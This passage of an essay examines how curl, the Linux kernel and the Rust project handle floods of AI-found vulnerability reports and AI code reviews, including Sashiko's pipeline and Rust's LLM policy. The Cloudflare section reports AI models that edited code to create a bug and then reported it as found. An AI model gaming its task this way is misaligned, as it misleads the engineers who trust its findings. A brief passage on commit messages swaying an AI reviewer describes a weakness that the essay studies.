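By October 2026, curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the reports are typically accurate but much too long, and that invented reports have been "practically gone" since spring.

| Period | Reports arriving | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
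|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | 1–2 a week | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 2025 | about 2 a week by July, 3–4 by September | under 5% | – |
| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day by May | 15–16% | about 43% (2026 average before November) |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

In May 2026, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. curl refused vulnerability reports throughout July so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers with paid support contracts were exempt, but everyone else's reports had to wait until August, however serious they were.

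The pressure continued after the pause. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 that he had spent most of that week sorting them. If each report still took three people half an hour, a day's ten reports would take 15 person-hours to check. In his letter of 14 November, he counted 18 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release and described how hard it was to make time for development.

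### Checking takes longer than fixing

Stenberg writes in his slides that assessing a report takes "hours to days per issue", that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. This exposes a weakness in limiting AI to detection, because reserving the fix for people protects the quicker part of the work. Deciding whether a finding is real and whether it matters takes longer, and it is the part most strained when findings arrive in large numbers.

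The observation is an experienced maintainer's estimate, and checking a report overlaps with fixing the bug. When curl's team thinks a report is valid, they draft a first patch partly to check that they understand the problem. A rule that people must write the fix therefore also encourages them to check the finding properly. Security fixes bring further work. For the October release, Stenberg prepared 55 patches to carry fixes into three older versions of curl, according to his weekly letter of 16 October 2026.

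People also have to check patches that AI writes. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests after a steep rise in AI-aided changes. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes their AI agents had made.

His slides also quote a cost estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, not including the cost of fixing any bugs.

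| | Whole scan | Per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Running the AI scan | $315 | about 9 cents |
| Checking the findings | about $128,000 | about $36 |

A vendor's example is weak evidence of typical costs, and this one omits how many findings were real. But the gap between the scanning and checking costs is so large that a free scan would save almost nothing, while halving the checking time would save $64,000.

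The company could instead check only the 1,000 findings that the scanner rated high-severity, which would take 500 hours and cost about $36,000. But the scanner's ratings would then determine which findings people read, and Rogers's experience suggests that such ratings can be badly wrong.

### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

In late October 2026, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to look for security flaws in important open-source projects. On 5 November, curl received 45 reported vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

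- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs.
- One was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the reports in this batch, 91% identified real bugs, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl's maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg still concluded that the reports were of high quality but mislabeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

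The maintainers rejected 40 of the 45 labels after examining the code, so they weren't just accepting them without checking. They also reconsider their own decisions. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided it was just a bug, according to his weekly letter of 18 April.

Outsiders can now check these judgements. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Each report starts with an "ASSESS" label, which the team later replaces with a severity or "NONE". Anyone can dispute the result, and the team will reassess it if the argument is convincing, according to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026).

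Public handling gives attackers a little more time to exploit a known flaw, so curl still handles high- and critical-severity flaws in private. Stenberg doesn't expect public handling to reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share it. In its vulnerability disclosure policy, the curl project also asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own words, without pasting in long AI-generated explanations.

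The curl project can assign its own CVE numbers, and Stenberg (2026) says in *a CVE dispute* that this lets the project decide which issues get one. But the CVE programme has an appeals process, and if curl refuses a number for a real vulnerability, someone else can issue it. The team therefore can't dismiss every low-severity report just to save time.

Calling a bug a vulnerability also affects when people work on it. In September, Aisle sent curl 160 problems that it said were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg's weekly letter of 25 September 2026 describes how the maintainers chose which to fix, in any order and with no deadline. Anthropic's batch also contained mostly ordinary bugs, but because they were reported as vulnerabilities, the maintainers worked "fiercely" for days to assess all 45.

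In Stenberg's experience, reporters almost never understate a problem's severity. An exaggerated severity label can therefore set the team's schedule, even if the team later rejects the label. AI tools also try combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use, so the team spends time on bugs that no user has ever run into. People still make each decision, but the reports largely determine which decisions they have to make that week.

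### Filtering findings before a maintainer sees them

One response is to check AI findings before they reach a maintainer. Scrutineer, an open-source tool for doing this, was developed for Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work. It was prompted partly by a trial in which Scrutineer's developer ran two AI scanners on curl's code. Most of the output didn't qualify under curl's disclosure policy, and the useful findings were hard to pick out from the rest.

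Scrutineer works in several steps:

1. An AI model reads the project's security policy and code, and records what the project promises to protect and what it leaves to its users.
2. The model lists every place where the code does something risky, such as running a command, and tries to trace a path by which an attacker's input could reach it.
3. For findings rated high or critical, a cheaper check sorts them into real, false, already fixed or uncertain. Serious findings that pass go through another, independent verification.
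4. A person approves each stage before the finding moves on, and nobody contacts the maintainer until a person has looked at it.

This moves much of the checking from maintainers to security engineers, who have chosen to do it. Maintainers can also limit what Scrutineer reports, because it leaves out problems that a project's written policy excludes.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses more automation to scan its own code. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes one AI model that searches for flaws and a separate agent that tries to disprove each one. The searching model must supply a test that demonstrates the flaw in the original code, because models sometimes edited the program to make an attack work and then reported the bug they had created. A different model then rechecks the surviving findings and considers whether an attacker could reach each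 flaw in Cloudflare's live systems.

The search produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 passed the first validation. Findings from another scanner brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong code base, which left 7,245 for its engineers to check. At 30 minutes each, that would still take more than 3,600 hours.

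Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many real flaws its system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. It could estimate how many real flaws the filter wrongly rejects by checking a sample of the rejections, as Google's AutoCommenter team did with its withheld comments.

curl's experience suggests that filtering out false findings wouldn't save much time. It would have removed only four of the 45 in Anthropic's batch. A filter that passed on only the five vulnerabilities would have saved far more, but it would also have hidden 36 real bugs. By 18 November, the maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems, so they evidently thought many of the ordinary bugs worth fixing.

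To reduce the load substantially, a filter has to judge which real bugs matter. Stenberg considers AI weak at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability. Whoever sets the filter's standard also decides which bugs maintainers see. Cloudflare sets the standard for its own code, but an open-source project may rely on an outside group and never see the findings that group rejects.

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers found that three in four maintainers use AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). An AI summary can hide a problem just as a filter can, though the maintainer can still read the full change.

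### Why curl keeps using AI

Despite the load, curl's maintainers have added AI tools of their own. In 2025 Stenberg found GitHub's AI reviewer "mostly underwhelming" and didn't use it, but the project has since adopted AI code analysers and bots that review proposed changes.

The curl project has also had good results from outside researchers. Aisle's engineers and AI tools have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports "nothing but positive experiences" and credits the skilled people behind the findings. Aisle's staff also contribute code. By September, Rogers, who now works there, was curl's fourth most frequent code contributor of 2026. Researchers who also help fix the code add to the project's capacity as well as its workload.

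Some AI reports justify the effort of checking them. Anthropic found a high-severity vulnerability that led curl to bring forward its October release. The project had published only two others of that severity since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Ignoring AI reports would have left that flaw for an attacker with similar tools to find.

Using several tools also makes maintainers less likely to mistake one tool's empty results for proof that the code is clean. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that neither Anthropic's Mythos model nor OpenAI's Codex Security was finding anything more in curl. The next day, he counted 29 reports from Aisle. According to Fort (2026), those reports led to six CVEs. Fort's post, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, appeared on the company's blog, and the company has an obvious interest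 in the comparison.

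## The Linux kernel's dispute over answering an AI reviewer

curl's maintainers decide for themselves how much of a reply an AI report deserves. In March 2026, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to argue about whether people who send in patches should have to answer an AI's comments on them.

Kernel developers send patches by email to public mailing lists, where other developers criticise them. Each subsystem, or part of the kernel, has maintainers who set its review customs and pass accepted patches up to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Sashiko, the AI reviewer, reads these patches and comments on them. It can't change the kernel's code, so its role is detection-only, but the kernel has no rule against people using AI to write patches.

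### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Roman Gushchin, who works for Google, announced Sashiko on 17 March 2026 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux, owns the project. Sashiko's instructions to its AI model build on a public set by Chris Mason, another kernel developer, with extra notes for particular subsystems.

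The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* page lists eleven stages, which amount to six steps:

1. The model works out what the patch is for, looks for flaws in the design, and checks that the code does what the author's description claims.
2. Five separate passes look for logic errors, memory mistakes, locking problems, security holes and misuse of hardware.
3. The model merges duplicate concerns from these passes.
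4. It compares the remaining concerns with those that earlier passes considered and dismissed, and keeps only the ones that hold up against the code.
5. It checks the survivors again, drops any it judges false, and estimates how severe the others are.
6. It writes up the rest as a polite email, with comments beside the relevant lines.

The check in step 5 determines whether a finding is real before any person reads it. Cloudflare uses a different model from the one that found the flaw for part of this check. At launch, Sashiko used one model for every stage, so a mistake about how the kernel works could go uncorrected from the first stage to the last.

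The instructions also determine how readily the reviewer reports a possible bug. The day after the launch, Gushchin (2026) told a colleague he thought Mason's instructions had strongly favoured avoiding false positives, even if the reviewer missed real bugs as a result. He understood that Mason wanted to relax them a little. Few people who receive the reviews will know about such a change, although anyone can read the instructions.

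### What the launch result measured

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel commits with a "Fixes:" tag, a line in which the author of a repair names the earlier change that caused the bug. He excluded no bugs for being too hard. Sashiko, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin doubted that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some bugs, such as performance problems, are nearly impossible to see by reading the code.

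Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, and the Linux Foundation's page suggests that Sashiko is therefore "already above the human level" in some sense. The comparison is unfair because a bug that reviewers catch never gets into the kernel and never needs a "Fixes:" tag, so they were bound to score zero. The result is still impressive, since it suggests that Sashiko can find about half of the bugs that now get past everyone, and newer models would probably find more.

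The test couldn't measure false alarms, because it used only changes known to contain a bug. The Linux Foundation's page puts the false-positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of the false positives as a grey zone. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of bug-free commits to test against. Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, replied that he wasn't sure any such commits existed.

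### Morton's proposal

Stoakes liked Sashiko at first. In the exchange with Gushchin, he praised its web interface and said he would fix some bugs it had reported in his patches. But he thought its reviews should not be emailed to memory-management developers until the false-positive rate had come down "a fair bit".

Gushchin promised not to turn on public emails for a subsystem unless its maintainers agreed. He also suggested sending only reviews that reveal severe bugs, or sending every review to the patch's author and copying maintainers only when something looked serious. He left these choices to the people who would receive the emails, and Facebook's experience with Infer suggests that such choices matter a great deal.

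The argument started over a patch set posted on 19 March to tidy up a helper function. Andrew Morton, who leads memory management, proposed that authors should have to respond to Sashiko's feedback, as Alden (2026) reports in *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Stoakes and other maintainers who work under Morton objected. (The Rust compiler project went the other way and ruled that AI comments can't block a change.)

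Morton had a reasonable case. Coverity's users often dismissed true findings because they looked difficult or because the tool had a bad reputation, and a duty to respond makes it harder to do that quietly. A mistake in the kernel's memory management can also crash any computer that runs Linux or expose it to attack, and Morton's first rule for that subsystem is "don't add bugs".

The proposal would have left authors free to disagree with the AI, so formally they would have kept control. But it would have made disagreeing harder, because an author who thought a comment was wrong would have had to work out why and explain it in public. A maintainer would then have had to decide whether the explanation was good enough, and Stoakes and his colleagues already had too little time to review the patches.

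### Accuracy per review and per comment

Morton pointed out that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews found real bugs. Stoakes answered that this was the rate per review and that the rate per comment was worse. Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, recounts the exchange in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026). He collected 204 Sashiko reviews of memory-management patches and extracted 466 findings from them, or about 2.3 per review.

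Suppose 60 of every 100 reviews contain exactly one real bug and the other 40 contain none. The share of correct comments then depends on how many comments each review has. The last column again assumes that a comment takes 15 minutes to check.

| Comments per review | Comments in 100 reviews | Share that are right | Checking time per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 25 minutes |
| 2.3 | 230 | 26% | about 58 minutes |
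| 5 | 500 | 12% | about 2 hours |

Morton and Stoakes could therefore both be right, because the first number matters to a maintainer asking whether Sashiko was worth running on a patch, and the second matters to an author who has to answer every comment. The 26% in the middle row is a minimum for Exelbierd's average, because a review that finds one real bug may find others. Exelbierd did not check which findings were correct, so his data can't show how far the true figure was above that minimum.

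The Linux Foundation's estimate of less than 20% false positives is much more favourable to Sashiko, but it is based on limited manual checks. If the estimate applies to individual comments, about 80% or more of them are right and Sashiko meets Coverity's target.

True findings can still be a nuisance if many of them are minor. Gushchin said at the launch that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or raised too many low-value issues. If 80% of 500 findings are true, someone has 400 problems to consider, and many may not be worth a new version of the patch. The maintainers of curl had the same trouble with Anthropic's reports, which were mostly accurate.

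The false-positive rate per comment also affects safety. In *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) suggests that a convincing false finding might lead developers to change correct code and break it, and questions the usual assumption that they ignore such findings. Another reader thought this fear overblown because they had rarely seen Sashiko wrongly insist on a fix.

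The danger depends on how many of Sashiko's comments are right. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers fix every real bug it reports, change the code in response to half of its false findings, and introduce a new bug in 30% of those unnecessary changes. If 12% of 500 comments were right, they would fix 60 bugs and create 66. If 80% were right, they would fix 400 and create 15. So if the Linux Foundation's estimate is roughly right, persuasive false alarms are a small risk compared with the benefit, though a new memory bug could do more harm than many of the small faults developers fixed.

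### Bugs that someone else wrote

Exelbierd was interested in two other things that might annoy people. One was that Sashiko might report the same old bug to everyone who touched the code nearby until somebody fixed it. But across 16 subsystems, only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as a duplicate, and both came from similar patches by the same author.

The other was that Sashiko reads the code around a patch and may report bugs that were already there. About 9% of findings were explicitly about such bugs. These findings appeared in only 19% of reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average and added about 19 lines. In a few reviews they took up more than three quarters of the text.

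These figures are probably too low, because Exelbierd's program searched for phrases such as "pre-existing" and so counted an old bug only if the review identified it as old. A reader commenting on LWN's notice about the analysis, *Exelbierd* (2026), pointed to a review that dealt entirely with existing problems and that the program would probably have missed. Exelbierd agreed that the program wouldn't have counted it.

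Facebook's Infer normally commented only on problems that a change had introduced, and Google's Tricorder mostly hid comments on unchanged lines. Sashiko's makers chose a wider view, with good reason, because a reviewer that ignored the surrounding code would miss problems in how new code interacts with old code. These problems made up another 12% of Sashiko's findings, and Exelbierd thinks they are arguably the hardest for a human reviewer to find.

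Morton's proposal, though, would have required about one patch author in five to respond to somebody else's bugs. Paul McKenney, a veteran kernel developer, commented that such bugs still need fixing, but that the person who sent the patch might not have to fix them, especially if that person is new. That seems right, because a newcomer who has just learned enough to change one function is poorly equipped to judge a locking fault in the next one, and may feel unable to say no.

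In the same discussion, a reader suggested buttons for marking a finding as correct, false or pre-existing, an idea Google's engineers would recognise, because people were already making these judgements and nobody was collecting them. Mason had done something similar by hand for bpf, a subsystem that runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel. He read developers' replies to AI reviews and adjusted the AI's instructions.

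### Arguing with a machine

Exelbierd also argued that an AI's false alarm differs from a colleague's, even if both take the same time to answer. When two developers argue about a correct patch, the reviewer learns how the code works and the author may learn to explain it better. When the reviewer is an AI, the author does the same work but the reviewer learns nothing. If a maintainer insists on an answer, the author also has to defend correct code, for show, to a reviewer that can't meaningfully be persuaded.

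Exelbierd suggested that kernel developers should be able to dismiss an AI finding because it seems wrong to them, without proving it wrong, since the project already trusts their instincts. A long-term record could show each developer which of the findings they dismissed turned out to be real bugs. But he acknowledged that managers or colleagues had used every such record he knew of against the people in it.

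His proposal lets authors reject findings with little effort, which Morton's doesn't. But an author who dismisses a finding by instinct gives no reason that concerns the code, so nobody else can tell the instinct from laziness until a bug turns up. A sensible compromise would let authors dismiss minor findings freely and ask them for a sentence or two about severe ones. Authors would then have to defend correct code only when the alleged bug was serious.

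Other developers disagreed with Exelbierd's premise. pbonzini (2026) notes in *Everyone insane or what?* that maintainers' reviews contain false positives too, and "we just call them questions". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his recent patch series. He thought its reviews were useful for authors who want a second opinion before taking up a maintainer's time, but not ready for maintainers to read. Another reader replied that a human reviewer at least learns from a mistake, and recalled the 30% limit on false positives that Coverity's makers suggested.

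A wrong finding can also teach the author something. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, found it a "productive learning exercise" to work out why a finding was false, but accepted that someone in a hurry might see this as purely a waste of time. Two other readers argued that code an AI misunderstands is often tricky enough to need a better comment. A wrong finding that leads to such a comment isn't an effective false positive by Google's definition.

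So the burden of answering Sashiko depends on whether the patch's author chose to use it. An author who consults it before sending a patch can stop when its comments are no longer useful, but one who is required to resolve its comments can't.

### Reviews that never come back clean

An author who fixes everything Sashiko reports in a patch series and resubmits it may get new findings. The fixes can introduce new mistakes, but the tool's design also makes new findings likely. According to the Linux Foundation's page, Sashiko may find different bugs when it reviews the same patch twice.

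Suppose a series contains ten real bugs, and each review has a 53.6% chance of finding any bug that remains. On average, the first review finds about five, the second finds two or three, and the third finds one. After four rounds, about half a bug is left. In practice the model would miss some bugs every time because it can't recognise them, but even in this simple version it takes several rounds before the reviews mostly stop finding new bugs.

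False alarms make it worse, because fixing the code doesn't stop new ones from appearing. If each patch has a 10% chance of attracting a false finding in each round, a perfect series of 18 patches has only a 15% chance of getting through a round without a false finding. An author who waits for a clean review would need six or seven rounds on average. Developers are used to fixing compiler warnings before they send a patch, but a compiler gives the same warnings for the same code, so they know when they are done.

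The number of review rounds is a good sign of who is in control. People are still judging the patch if the author or a maintainer decides that the remaining comments don't matter. But if the author keeps resending it until the comments stop, Sashiko in effect controls whether the patch goes forward, even though nobody gave it that authority. A rule that authors must respond would need to specify when they can stop.

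A patch's commit message, in which the author explains the change, can also sway an AI reviewer, as a similar description did with the Selenium change in CRBugBench. Sashiko is more exposed to this because it starts by working out the patch's purpose and comparing the code with the author's claims. That comparison needs the message, but the later passes could look for locking or memory faults without it. An author who believes a wrong explanation will put it in the message, and if the AI reviewer accepts it, the review will look like independent support.

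AI review may also give newcomers less practice. People learn to review kernel code partly by making mistakes and having someone explain them in detail. If Sashiko catches a missing lock before anyone else sees the patch, the newcomer can add the lock without learning how to notice the next one. The experience in *Neat* suggests that arguing with the tool can replace some of this practice. But that developer admitted to being confused by some of Sashiko's proposed solutions, and a beginner would be less likely to recognise a bad one. No one has measured this effect well yet, and any resulting shortage of skilled reviewers would take years to appear.

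### Whether a tool can vouch for a patch

A related question is whether a tool should be able to give a patch the "Reviewed-by" tag, which records who reviewed it. Under the "reviewer's statement of oversight" in the kernel's documentation, anyone who gives the tag declares that they have examined the patch, are satisfied with the author's response to any concerns, and consider the change worthwhile.

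A review that finds nothing still provides some information. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of patches contain a serious bug. If Sashiko finds 53.6% of these bugs and wrongly comments on 10% of the clean patches, a patch that gets no comments has about a 1% chance of containing a serious bug. That is roughly half the original risk, which is useful to a maintainer with too many patches to read.

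But the tag does more than indicate a low chance of error. It also names a person whom a maintainer can ask why the change seemed worthwhile, or trust less next time. An AI review might count as evidence without counting as someone's judgement. Kernel developers already credit automated testers with a "Reported-by" tag when they find a bug, and a separate label could record AI reviews. Giving Sashiko the same tag as a person would make it harder to see which patches no human reviewer had read.

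### Torvalds and the spread of AI

Torvalds defended AI review in July, during an argument set off by Sashiko. He said Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects" and called AI a tool and "clearly a useful one" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). He took a similar view in November 2025, when he wrote that the kernel's rules shouldn't treat AI as anything special (discussion quoted in Brown, *Zack's Kernel News*).

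This answers people who want to keep AI out of the kernel, but Stoakes hadn't asked for that in March. Someone can accept that Sashiko is a useful tool and still think nobody should have to reply to it. Google also treats its analysers as ordinary tools, and it switches off the ones that annoy people.

*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a later announcement, made in August by Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code. He had secured a budget through Meta for reviewing patches with AI, and was running several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems. The same resources would also help write and edit commit messages. Using several models makes it less likely that one model's mistake goes unnoticed, but a fluent message written by AI could mislead all of them, and human reviewers too.

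In October, maintainers decided to stop requiring an "Assisted-by" tag on patches that people write with AI. Posch reports that the decision was controversial but seemed certain to go ahead. The decision fits Torvalds's view, since nobody labels a patch with the name of the text editor used to write it. But it also removes a signal that reviewers might have used, since people in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated. Without the tag, maintainers will also find it harder to measure how much of the kernel's code AI writes or how often that code fails.

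By then, Torvalds was experimenting with AI-generated code himself. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) describes how he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up some memory operations.

### More fixes and fewer reviewers

Much of the kernel's repair work now results from AI, but it isn't always clear whether AI found the bugs, wrote the fixes, or did both. In August, Torvalds described unusually large updates as a "new normal" and attributed the number of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. In November, he gave "various AI fixes" as one reason for the size of a test version of Linux 7.4. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* took this to mean that AI had written the fixes, but he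 could equally have meant that people fixed bugs AI had found.

Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) also quotes some good news from the same message. Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of bpf, had told Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. If the trend in bpf continues, it would suggest that a flood of findings can shrink as developers work through the old bugs, at least in a subsystem with enough people to do it.

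Stoakes's experience is better evidence that AI is writing more of the patches. On 10 November, he announced that he would stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains because of the number of "AI-generated series". He told The Register that he used to see AI-generated work about once a week, then every day, and that it now made up half of the patches he saw in review. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* reports that he stopped reviewing memory-management code and the related Rust code. He remains a maintainer elsewhere in the kernel.

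In March he was worried about AI comments on patches that people had written, but by November he was overwhelmed by AI-written patches. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* quotes his July warning that a thousand sloppy contributions, left to two or three people, kill a project. According to the same article, other memory-management developers supported him, and several agreed that the workload had become unsustainable.

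A strict detection-only rule would have banned those patches on paper, but it would have been hard to enforce because reviewers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a patch. It would also have banned useful AI-written patches. Still, the episode shows how using AI to write patches can affect using it to find bugs. Someone who knows the code well enough to recognize mistakes has to check Sashiko's findings. Stoakes could do that, but AI-written patches used up the time he had for it.

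Sashiko's makers see AI review as part of the solution. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (2026), Gushchin and Brewer write that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. They argue that coding agents don't speed up development on their own, because someone still has to establish that a patch can be trusted. Both work for Google, which supplies Sashiko's model, but Stoakes's inbox supports their claim.

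It is less clear that Sashiko relieves the shortage. If the AI-written half of the patches Stoakes reviews came on top of the human-written half, his workload had doubled, and an AI reviewer would have to halve the time he spent on each patch to bring it back to its old level. Finding more bugs doesn't by itself save that time. It reduces a maintainer's work if authors fix the bugs before the maintainer opens the patch, but adds to it if the maintainer has to read the AI's comments, the author's answers and another version of the series.

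## The Rust compiler's rule that AI may review but not create

Rust is a programming language designed to prevent the memory errors common in older languages such as C. In August 2026, five teams in the Rust project adopted rules for rust-lang/rust, the repository that contains Rust's compiler and standard library. Under these rules, a patch's author doesn't have to answer an AI's comment unless a human reviewer asks them to. This is nearly the opposite of the duty to respond that Morton proposed for the kernel.

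The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* lets contributors use language models to answer questions, analyse, check, suggest and review, but "not to create." This is close to a detection-only rule, though its exceptions let AI write some code. The policy also covers what people may do with an AI's findings, which a plain detection-only rule leaves open.

### What the Rust teams wanted to protect

Nelson (2026) drafted the policy and explains the reasons for it in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. A polished pull request used to show that its author had put in effort and understood the code, so reviewers were reluctant to close one and treated its author as a possible future colleague who deserved mentoring. AI can now produce equally polished work for someone who doesn't understand it and won't come back.

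Reviewers were already short of time. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote, and more people wanted to write code than to review it. Some contributors pasted reviewers' questions into a chatbot and replied with its answers. Nelson calls this a waste of everyone's time, since the reviewers could have asked a chatbot themselves.

Nelson argues that reviewing is mostly deciding whether a change is a good idea and takes the right approach, among other things, and that the code is the smallest part of a change. On this view, people need to be the ones who decide whether a problem matters and how to fix it, and writing the fix is useful mainly because it helps them do that.

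### Four limits on AI findings and reviews

Contributors may use AI to find bugs, but they must personally verify each bug, disclose that they used AI, and write the report in their own words. The rule guards against invented reports like the ones curl received, because the sender has to check the bug first. It wouldn't have helped much with curl's later problem of too many accurate reports.

AI reviews are also advisory, so no team may merge or reject a change based on one alone. Without this limit, authors could keep resubmitting patches until the AI had no more comments, as they might with Sashiko.

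The third limit, the endorsement rule, is that an AI's comment can't block a change until a human reviewer says they want the author to address it. The reviewer is responsible for analyzing the comment themselves and can't treat it like a failed automated test. An author who disagrees can then argue with a person who has taken a position and might be persuaded.

Suppose an AI leaves six comments on a patch, two of them matter, and each takes 15 minutes to check or to answer. An author who had to answer all six would spend an hour and a half. Under the endorsement rule, the author answers only the two that matter and saves an hour. But a reviewer who checks all six to find those two spends an hour and a half, and Rust is short of reviewers.

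A reviewer can avoid that work by ignoring the comments, which misses the two real problems, or by rubber-stamping all six. The endorsement rule, like Google's "Please fix" button, therefore works best with a precise tool. The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* advises reviewers to configure AI tools to produce fewer false positives and trivial comments, which it calls "common, exhausting failure modes".

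The guide also suggests having AI write a rule for an ordinary code checker where possible, instead of asking it to look for the same mistake in every patch. This costs less, and people who don't use AI can run the checker too. The checker also gives the same result each time, so authors know when they have finished.

Finally, an AI review can't replace a human review that a team requires, though the team may let people merge some changes without review. Authors must also check their own code, whatever an AI has said about it. An employee at Beko worried that reviewers might assume the bot would have mentioned any other issue, and the policy guards against that.

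The rule ensures that a person reviews the change, but not that they look carefully at code the AI didn't flag. The AI's comments may steer the reviewer's attention, as they did in Tufano's experiment, and the policy doesn't require hiding those comments until the reviewer has finished.

People also have some control over the bots. A maintainer must approve each review bot once before it can post, and anyone can block its account. Blocking protects a person from a noisy bot, but it may also hide the bot's faults from the people who could fix them. Google found this when it let each programmer hide the style checkers they disliked.

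### Where AI may still write code

Contributors may submit trivial AI-written changes if they disclose them. A change is trivial if there is only one way to write it, or if the alternatives are nearly identical, as with a corrected typo or a repaired link. Because the definition depends on how much there is to decide, a short change may not be trivial. In the billing example, a two-line check for missing records wouldn't qualify, because the programmer could instead find out why the records go missing.

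Larger AI-written changes are possible under an experiment, with these conditions:

- A reviewer has agreed in advance to look at the change.
- The change is very unlikely to affect soundness, which is the compiler's guarantee that it will reject programs that break Rust's safety rules.
- Tests cover every edge case that the author or reviewer can think of.
- The author and the reviewer both commit to fully understanding the code.

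Reviewing AI-written code is voluntary, so a reviewer in Stoakes's position could decline it. Members of the Rust organisation may ignore the soundness condition, though the policy strongly discourages this. A useful rule of thumb for reviewers is to keep AI-written code out of places "where wrong code does not look wrong". People must also write all documentation and error messages.

The Rust Project's *Agent instructions* turn these rules into directions for AI coding agents. If a bug affects soundness, the agent may find or write a test that fails because of the bug, but must then stop before planning a fix. This limits the agent almost entirely to detection, and it works better than most such roles because anyone can run the test and see the failure. A reviewer still has to check that the test expects the right behaviour.

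The experiment also has a "circuit breaker." If AI created more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window, the project stops merging new AI-created ones for at least ten days and until their share falls below half. This is meant to prevent AI from overwhelming the code base or becoming necessary for contributors to keep up.

Suppose the project merges 600 pull requests in six weeks. The pause begins if 301 of them are AI-created. If people keep contributing at the same pace while AI-created merges stop, the AI-created share falls below half within a day or so. The policy recommends automating the pause, and if the project applied it promptly, it would usually last the minimum ten days.

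The breaker is a crude safeguard. It counts a thousand-line change the same as a ten-line one, and it misses AI-written code that nobody disclosed. It also allows AI-written changes to stay at 49% indefinitely, whether or not anyone understands them. But the policy describes the pause partly as a time to discuss how the experiment is going, and a rough count may be good enough for that.

### Whether typing the fix means deciding it

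Under the policy, a contributor may ask AI for possible solutions, learn from them, and write one from scratch in their own style. They don't have to disclose this, because nobody else sees the AI's output. But if they start from AI-written code and edit it, the result counts as AI-created no matter how much they change it.

The policy could therefore treat two nearly identical fixes differently. One contributor has AI write a repair and then rewrites 90% of it. Another reads the same repair and then writes the same idea from memory. Only the second fix counts as human work, because the policy is based on where the text came from, not the idea.

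Human control depends more on who comes up with the idea for a fix than on who types it. Suppose AI suggests three ways to handle a missing customer record: skip it, stop with an error, or create a blank one. A programmer who picks the first and types it has made a choice, but only among the AI's options, and none of them involves finding out why the record is missing. A person who types a fix has really decided on it only if they understand the problem well enough to reject all the suggestions.

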